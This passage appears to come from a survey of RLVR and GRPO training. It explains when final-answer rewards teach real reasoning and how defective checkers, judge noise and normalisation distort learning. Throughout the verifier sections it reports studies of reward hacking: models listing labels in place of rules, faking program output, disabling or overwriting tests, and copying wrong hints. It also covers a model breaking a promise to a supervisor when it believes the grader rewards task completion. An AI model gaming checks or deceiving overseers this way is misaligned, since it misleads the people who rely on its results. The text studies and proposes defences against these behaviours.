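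The models in these experiments had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the measured limits come from one run each. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold. The direction of the effect is better supported than the exact numbers.

### When final answers can teach the steps

A chain of reasoning involves many choices, and a final score doesn't show which ones mattered. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove under what conditions training can still find the correct steps.

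In the simplified model, a response consists of $S$ steps. At each step, the policy picks one of a fixed set of operations, which determines the next token. A checker accepts or rejects the finished response without scoring individual steps. Training uses only accepted responses and changes only how likely the policy is to pick each operation at each step.

The central quantity is the task-advantage ratio, which compares the chance of passing with and without a given operation at a given step:

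$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{operation picked})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{operation not picked})}$$

The average update to an operation's score has the same sign as $1 - 1/\rho$, so training makes the operation more likely if $\rho > 1$ and less likely if $\rho < 1$. If we treat the choice between deriving and guessing as one such step, $\rho$ for deriving is $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$ for the weak model in the multiple-choice example and $0.60/0.25 = 2.4$ for the stronger model.

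The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The correct chain always passes.
- No two operations produce the same token from the same starting point.
- At every step the correct operation has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$, for some positive $\alpha$, and every other operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for every policy that is at least as likely as the starting policy to pick each correct step.

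Under these assumptions, with a suitable batch size and learning rate, training very probably reaches a pass rate of at least $1 - \epsilon$ within

$$T \approx C\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{S^2 \log(S/m)}{m^2}, \qquad m = \min(\epsilon, p_0)$$

updates. Here $C$ is a constant and $p_0$ is the starting probability of the least likely correct step. Doubling the length of the chain slightly more than quadruples the number of updates, which is manageable. So does halving $p_0$, if it is smaller than $\epsilon$. Skills that the model rarely uses before training therefore take much longer to learn.

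The size of $\alpha$ depends on the problem. If each wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by $\lambda$, then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, however long the chain is. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this lower bound is 1, and training is fast.

Parity is a much harder case, because the model must find which of $d$ bits to multiply together. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, and a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the others are correct too. If the model starts from random choices, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 bits, so the number of updates needed grows exponentially with $d$.

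Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems resemble the easy case, since language models often reach correct answers despite some mistakes. But the better a model recovers from its mistakes, the weaker the training signal to avoid them. If a wrong step lowers the chance of passing by only a tenth ($\lambda = 0.9$), the guaranteed $\alpha$ drops to 0.11.

They also prove that training can fail on a very simple problem. The prompt is the number 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model adds two more numbers, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts the sequences 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. Always writing 1 passes every time, while always writing 2 passes only when the prompt is 1.

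Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. If the first number it writes is 1, the chain passes when the second is also 1, which has probability $p$. If the first number is 2, the chain passes only when the prompt is 1 and the second number is 2, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Writing 1 first is therefore better only if $p > (1-p)/2$, which means $p > 1/3$.

A policy that starts below one third converges to always writing 2 and stays at a 50 percent pass rate, while one that starts above one third reaches 100 percent. The checker, problem and algorithm are the same, so the starting policy alone determines the outcome.

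These theorems describe a model with a fixed set of operations that training can only reweight. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure or predict the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A third possibility is that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. The ratio is then close to 1 for every step, and a final-answer score rewards good and bad reasoning equally.

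In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this with two measures. To compute the first, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at that point, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

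The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers remove the stated answer and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. This test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

They trained several small models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can check. For the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

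To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues also trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct-answer model. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This suggests that the low scores were not just a quirk of the measures.

The results were mixed, however. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers also found two ways to improve the results while keeping final-answer scores. On eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and final accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the reward raised both measures, with little change in accuracy.

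Reasoning with low causal importance can still be valid, since a model can settle on an answer and then give a sound explanation for it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems, with a score that depended on the answer and the format. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 46.0 to 91.31 percent, but the reasoning often contained invalid steps.

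### The case that final answers favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that final-answer scoring usually improves the reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $s$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, and let $p_s$ and $p_u$ be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning end in the right answer. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound rollout is

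$$\frac{(1-s)(p_s - p_u)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the scores. This is positive whenever $p_s > p_u$, and the average for unsound rollouts is then negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises with every update, even if it starts low.

The same formula gives the −0.06 in the multiple-choice example if "derivation" and "guess" replace "sound" and "unsound". The two sides agree on the mathematics but compare different things. Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and leads to the right answer, so a derivation that goes wrong counts as unsound. If all 20 derivations that pass are sound, the other 180 rollouts are unsound, and 25 of those (14 percent) pass. Sound rollouts then get an average advantage of +1.86, while attempted derivations as a whole get −0.06.

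Both averages are correct, but the policy can't sample successful derivations without also sampling failed ones. Both kinds begin similarly, so training makes the tokens that start a derivation slightly less likely overall, while making the tokens that distinguish a good derivation from a bad one more likely. The outcome depends on whether derivations improve before they become rare, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's race.

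Wen and colleagues are therefore right when attempting a derivation, and taking each correct step in it, makes the model more likely to pass than the alternatives it samples would. This is likely for a capable model on questions with open-ended answers. Their critics are right when a shortcut passes more often than attempting the derivation, which is more likely if the model is weak, there are few possible answers, one label dominates or the checker has a loophole. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training would then reinforce errors that happen to produce right answers.

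Their experiments suggest that the favourable case is common in mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained on about 17,000 problems that have whole-number answers. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. When they counted only answers whose reasoning a judge accepted, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 questions came out after the original model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them. The trained model showed no such gain on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

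Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on the judge's view of the reasoning. They collected responses from different stages of their training run and trained copies of the original model to imitate them. Copies trained on responses from later stages did better on AIME, even when the judge had found errors in those responses.

The improvement was incomplete. After 400 steps, nearly all rollouts for most training questions ended in the right answer, but for the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70 percent of them. When every rollout in a group passes, every advantage is zero, so final-answer scoring can't correct the flawed reasoning that remains.

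## What happens when the model finds a weakness in the checker?

The lucky guesses and unsound derivations described so far end in the right answer, but a checker can also accept wrong results. GRPO then gives them as much credit as correct ones. A policy that can produce such results reliably may learn to do so. In published experiments, the harm to the policy's real ability ranges from no measurable loss to almost complete loss.

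### Labels instead of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because a correct rule can take many forms, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference. It accepts any rule that picks out all the eastbound trains and no westbound ones.

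A model can satisfy this checker by copying the labels from the prompt: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The list passes even though it contains no rule and can't classify a new train. GPT-5-mini gave a plain list like this on one puzzle. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition only named particular cars. Helff and colleagues think this suggests pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asks for a rule, and a list phrased as a rule comes closer to complying.

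Their detection test checks the same answer on the original puzzle and on a copy that renames every train and car but keeps colours and other attributes the same. A rule such as "carries a red car" works on both versions, but an answer that just lists names fails on the copy because the old names no longer occur. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to closed models.

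Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, an open model with a well-documented training process. All of these models were trained with RLVR. They found no shortcuts in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which they class as models without RLVR. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Gupta and Joshi report that one model took shortcuts on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

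These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison can't show that RLVR is the cause. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of one base model with Olmo 3's pipeline and changed only the checker. One copy earned reward for passing on the original puzzle, and the other for passing on the renamed one. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward the model received and the reward it would have earned on renamed puzzles. According to Gupta and Joshi, this began at about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the stricter checker, which used the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

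Renaming only catches shortcuts that depend on names. A "rule" that fully described each eastbound train, colour by colour, could still pass, because renaming doesn't change the attributes. The near-zero gap is good evidence that listing disappeared, but weaker evidence that the model always found the intended pattern.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

With real checkers, researchers often can't measure the true reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues avoided this problem in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always verify. They started with a perfect checker and gave it one defect at a time. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and both of their main models began at roughly 20 percent accuracy.

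| Defect in the checker | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

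False negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. This held even for a checker that rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then learned the arithmetic. Random errors also mostly delayed learning.

In a plateau, the policy improves for a while and then stops. With the checker that accepted near misses, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. Most groups of answers then had identical scores, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy learned to open with it and still did the arithmetic much as before. Most of its answers were correct, but improving would have earned it little extra reward.

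"Python" was much more destructive because the policy learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented output, rather than just insert the word. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave about −33.05.

The formula for pass/fail advantages shows how this can destroy a skill. Suppose six of eight rollouts contain the trigger word and pass with wrong answers. The other two attempt the sum properly, and one gets it right. Seven rollouts pass and one fails, so each pass gets $\sqrt{1/7} \approx +0.38$ and the failure gets $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$. The two proper attempts average −1.13, even though one is right, while each rollout with the trigger word gets +0.38. Training therefore pushes the policy away from doing the sum.

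### Which triggers do harm

To find out why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 copies of OLMo3-7B, each against a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. They measured two things before training. One was how often the phrase appeared in the model's responses. The other was its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

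Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give to response $y$. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than average. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
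| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that correlate with correct arithmetic led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare at first, because the policy could use them and still do the sum. Phrases that correlate with incorrect arithmetic caused a collapse if they were common at first and tended to fade if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy trained on it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. However, each row is a single run, and repeating a prompt is probably easy to learn, so the difference between 5.9 and 12.8 percent doesn't establish a general threshold.

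The effect on training also depends on how often the checker accepts the trigger. When it accepted "python" responses only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy initially fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policy didn't exploit the defect and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that proper arithmetic eventually passes more than 85 percent of the time, which is well above 50 percent but only slightly above 80.

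The checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to the damage. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and halved its range, so that it tolerated only overestimates or only underestimates. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, especially with OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy's answers in one direction. The damage also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive defect in the main experiment had no effect on it.

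Occasional access to the perfect checker helped. With it on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued mostly improved after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The defective checker then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so all the useful learning came from the perfect checker.

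The three outcomes also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds with the smaller models. But the task was simple and the researchers inserted the defects themselves, so the experiments are better evidence of how the damage happens than of how common it is.

### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the same process mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 50 to 60 percent and $q$ from 20 to 40 percent. The measured reward rises by 10 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 40 to 36 percent.

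Their main result gives the condition under which $q$ grows. It sorts responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of that group, which is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that log-probability fastest. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

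The squared term can't be negative, and it has weight $q$. The more accepted errors there are, the more they contribute to the update, which can make them more common still. The other term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. This term can be negative, in which case it counteracts the increase in accepted errors.

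In the simplest case, the policy has three possible responses, one of each kind, and training adjusts a separate number for each. The first term is −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes $q > 1/2$. The kind of accepted response that is more common at the start therefore grows relative to the other.

A language model produces all its responses from the same weights, so its tipping point can be different. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of simple one-step decisions, accuracy fell from the start when errors initially made up half of the accepted responses. When errors began at 30 percent, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and when they began at 10 percent, accuracy improved along with the reward. The condition also describes only the current moment, so a share of errors that is growing now may shrink later.

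They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. The checker could give the same verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The policy would sample the same responses and receive the same updates in both, so the logs would match and any detector based on them would raise an alarm equally often. The proof doesn't cover methods that use information about correctness from outside the checker, such as having a person read some of the responses or running a second check like the renamed train puzzles.

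To test the theory, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker scored only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

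They had set up the experiment to make this likely. Before GRPO, they trained the model on a mixture of examples in which 30 percent were correct and another 30 percent copied the hint, so about half of the examples the checker would accept were errors. In further runs, they audited accepted responses to see which were actually correct. They used the errors they found to adjust each update, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would have changed how fast acceptance was rising. In theory, whatever probability the errors lose then goes to correct responses. Accuracy reached 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and 97.2 percent when they audited all of them.

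### Weaknesses that did little

Some defective checkers have caused no measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems with either the original tests or only the extra ones, using five random seeds for each.

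The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang scored both models on held-out problems with the extra tests. The model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead, and the estimated upper limit of the difference was 0.75 points. Both improved on the original model.

Less reward went to wrong programs than the 8.37-point figure suggests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.57 percent were wrong. Many of the other discrepancies came from quirks of the test suites. The share confirmed as wrong was similarly large for two other small models, at 45 and 63 percent.

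The policy apparently didn't learn to look for these bugs. Accepted errors were about as frequent in the first steps as later, and they didn't become more common when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of bugs, all 55 programs Zhang examined were different. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it a new way to pass. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might find more to exploit.

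*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a worse result. When its researchers added problems whose tests let wrong programs pass, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly partway through training. The added problems came from unfiltered public training data and may have had other faults, so this comparison isolates the effect of weak tests less well than Zhang's. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude that weak tests are generally harmless.

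In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a much more obvious opportunity to exploit the checker. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the problem or disabling the test. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether it solved the original problem.

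Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the task itself, although cheating would have earned them the same reward. The researchers then trained these six to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but these included some that passed by disabling it, so 1.2 percent of the examples were cheats.

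With this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90 percent of rollouts at their peak. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. A higher concentration of bad examples had a stronger effect on small models. When 100 of 2,000 examples (5 percent) were cheats, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time, even though the larger set had contained more bad examples, roughly 190.

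The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target number to one it could reach.

A model that resists cheating in this experiment may still cheat in another. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a study in which Phi-4-mini, another small model, could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded, and it ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of cases, with a true accuracy of 1.2 percent.

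### What decides the outcome

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Exploits compete with honest work much as guesses compete with derivations. Let $h$ be the share of rollouts that use an exploit, $e$ the chance that such a rollout passes, and $w$ the chance that any other rollout passes. If we treat using the exploit as a single choice and leave out the division by the standard deviation, the average push towards it is

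$$h(1-h)(e-w)$$

The push toward the exploit is zero if the policy never tries it. This is consistent with the behavior of the instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python", and may explain why imitating a few examples of cheating had such a large effect in Countdown-Code. The push is about eleven times as strong at $h = 0.13$ as at $h = 0.01$, so a common exploit can come to dominate the policy's answers while a rare one is still uncommon.

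Meanwhile, the policy is getting better at the real task, which raises $w$. If the exploit works half the time and the success rate of honest work rises from 20 to 86 percent, $e - w$ goes from +0.30 to −0.36 and the incentive reverses. It never reverses for an exploit that always works. Hard problems keep $w$ low, which would also explain why the models in Helff and colleagues' study took most of their shortcuts on hard puzzles.

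An exploit also spreads more easily if the same behaviour works on many prompts. Listing labels, copying hints and writing "python" each work on every prompt in their task. Zhang's weak tests accepted different wrong programs on different problems, so learning an exploit for one problem helped little with the next. A wrong program that passed also earned no more than a correct one, so training did not push the policy away from correct code.

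When an exploit takes over, its effect on accuracy depends on whether the policy can use it and still do the task. A policy that learns to say "Certainly" can still add correctly, so accuracy plateaus, whereas copying a wrong hint rules out giving the right answer, so accuracy collapses.

This account doesn't explain some results. The phrase "Let me verify" always earned a pass but still became less common, probably because the policy changed its phrasing as it learned to add. The formula also doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated after seeing the same examples as the Qwen models.

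### Does training make models attend to graders in general?

Besides learning particular exploits, a model could learn more generally to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. They tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if they said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the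 figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model had become much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewards. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. However, RLVR may not generally increase reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Helff and colleagues did find shortcuts in Olmo 3, so a model can perhaps learn to exploit a particular checker without becoming more reward-seeking in general, although the two studies may have tested different versions of Olmo 3.

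## How does training turn small scoring errors into large updates?

The exploits described so far work because the policy can repeat them, but graders also make small, random errors. A judge might give an answer 0.51 on one try and 0.49 on another. Such errors can grow before they reach the model's weights. A pass mark in the grader can turn that 0.02 difference into a full point. GRPO can also enlarge it, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the differences within each group to roughly the same size, however small they were.

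### How much judges' scores vary

In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three judges each grade the same 100 responses to legal and financial tasks four times. The average standard deviation of a response's total score was 1.45 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 3.06 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.42 for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent judge, gave 24 percent of the responses more than one score.

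Grading the same text repeatedly misses part of the error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people in 55 ways meant to leave its content and quality unchanged, such as discussing the travellers in a different order. Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same score to the same text, but its scores changed when the wording did. For the better plans for eight people, rewording produced about 2.6 times as much variance as regrading the same text, averaged over three judges. The standard deviation across rewordings was about one point on a ten-point scale. These errors aren't entirely random, since a policy could learn which presentation a judge favours.

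### A worked example

Suppose eight answers each have a true quality of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, although 0.05 is close to the figure for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The judge gives the answers 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.58. Because the answers are equally good, the differences between the scores give no useful training signal.

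The designer can use these scores as they are or turn them into pass/fail scores with a pass mark of 0.50. The algorithm can subtract the group's mean and stop there, or it can also divide by the standard deviation. That makes four combinations:

| Score | Algorithm | Typical advantage | Advantage of the answer scored 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Subtracts the mean | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| Fine | Subtracts the mean and divides | 1 | +0.20 |
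| Pass/fail | Subtracts the mean | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pass/fail | Subtracts the mean and divides | 1 | +1 |

The pass mark alone makes the typical advantage ten times as large, and the division alone makes it twenty times as large. Using both also makes it twenty times as large, because the division always brings the typical advantage to 1. The increase can be much larger for an answer close to the pass mark. The advantage of the answer scored 0.51 grows a hundredfold, from +0.01 to +1, although its true quality is the same as the other answers'.

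Now suppose all eight answers have a true quality of 0.80 and the judge makes the same errors. The scores run from 0.72 to 0.88, so every answer passes and every pass/fail advantage is zero. The fine scores are as far apart as before, so their typical advantage is still 0.05 without normalisation and 1 with it. Pass/fail scoring therefore magnifies noise when answers are near the cutoff and removes it when they are far from it, while normalised fine scoring magnifies it in both cases.

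At a quality of 0.60, each answer has a 2.3 percent chance of failing by mistake, so about 17 percent of groups of eight contain at least one failure. Usually there is only one, and it gets −2.65 after division by the group's standard deviation, as any lone failure would. The pass mark makes the error rare, but the division makes it large when it occurs. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, pass/fail scoring is noisier than fine scoring for qualities between about 0.36 and 0.64, and less noisy outside that range. Pass/fail scoring also discards real differences between answers that all pass, which matters when choosing how many score levels to use.

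### Signal and noise in a group

Real groups contain some differences in quality as well as noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as $r_i = f_i + e_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's real quality and $e_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and the normalised advantage is

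$$A_i \approx \frac{(f_i - \bar{f}) + (e_i - \bar{e})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}}$$

Dividing by the spread of the scores mostly rescales real differences in quality when those differences are much larger than the scoring errors. But if the responses are almost equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division scales that noise up to a typical size of 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much one group counts relative to another. It leaves the ratio of signal to noise within each group unchanged, because it scales both by the same factor. Suppose a second prompt in the same batch has answers whose real quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge's noise is again 0.05. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the typical advantage in this group is about 0.21, roughly four times as large as in the group of equal answers. After the division,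 the typical advantage in both groups is 1, so the group whose score differences are only noise counts as much as the group whose differences mostly reflect quality.

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a response whose real quality is one standard deviation above its group's average gets a positive advantage with probability

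$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)/\tau^2}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight with noise of 0.05, this is almost 100 percent if the real spread is 0.20, but only 67 percent if it is 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the signs as they are and gives both groups equally large updates.

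Random errors push in different directions in different groups, so they partly cancel over many updates. The division also enlarges errors that consistently favour the same behaviour, and these don't cancel.

### A small reward that took over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when the division enlarges a small reward that the policy can influence. The policy carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. Wang added a reward for correctly predicting what the policy would observe next, which could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1. A program rather than a judge checked the predictions.

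The extra reward looks too small to matter next to 10 points. But early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed, and then only the small rewards differed. Let $s_i$ be the prediction score of attempt $i$ and $\lambda$ the weight that Wang gave it. Leaving out a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage in such a group is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

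The weight cancels, so reducing it doesn't help as long as these scores dominate the differences in the group. Advantages in these groups reached 5 to 9, whereas without the division they were about 0.1. (They could exceed 2.65 because the software computed the standard deviation over as many as 200 individual steps from the four attempts.)

With the prediction reward, Qwen3-4B's success rate ended at about 1 percent. The policy had learned to stay in familiar situations, where it could predict every observation, until it ran out of time. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 gave the same result. When Wang kept the reward and removed only the division, the success rate was 51.6 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO without the reward.

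Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4 percent but didn't collapse to zero. The policy couldn't influence the random numbers, so they interfered with learning but gave the policy nothing else to optimize. Most of these results come from single runs with a quarter of the usual training. The collapse with prediction scores is better established, since it occurred in eleven runs with different model sizes, weights and group sizes.

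### One vote out of forty

Normalisation can undo part of the reliability that a score should gain from averaging many people's opinions. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit. Several people had answered each request, usually with different titles. One possible reward for a recommended title is the share of those people who named it.

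Suppose 40 people answered, and only one of eight generated lists contains a title that any of them named. If one person named that title, the list scores $1/40 = 0.025$ and the other seven score 0. The standard deviation is about 0.0083, and the successful list's advantage is +2.65. If all 40 people had named the title, the list would score 1 and the standard deviation would be 0.331, but the advantage would still be +2.65.

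This can't happen with scores of 0 or 1. Any group of eight that contains both scores has a standard deviation between 0.331, when one list's score differs from the other seven, and 0.5, when the group splits evenly. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Fine scores have no comparable limit until the standard deviation is so small that the constant $\varepsilon$ in GRPO's formula dominates the denominator.

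Li and colleagues call the forty-fold case a worst case, but in one run with averaged votes and normalisation, a small Llama model became unstable after about 850 steps. Once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, another model trained normally with the same kind of reward. It performed about as well as a version trained with full credit for any title that at least one person had named, and normalisation helped both versions. The calculation shows a risk, but it doesn't show that fractional scores usually make training unstable.

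### Forecasts that become too certain

The randomness can also come from the world instead of the grader. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to search for news and estimate the probabilities of future events. One of its rewards was based on the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities that the evidence supports, but this may no longer hold after normalisation.

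Suppose the evidence supports an 80 percent chance that an event will happen, and the rollouts report probabilities close to 80 percent. Their scores differ little if the event happens, and about four times as much if it doesn't. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each case, which removes this fourfold difference, so the surprising outcome has only a quarter of its proper weight relative to the expected one.

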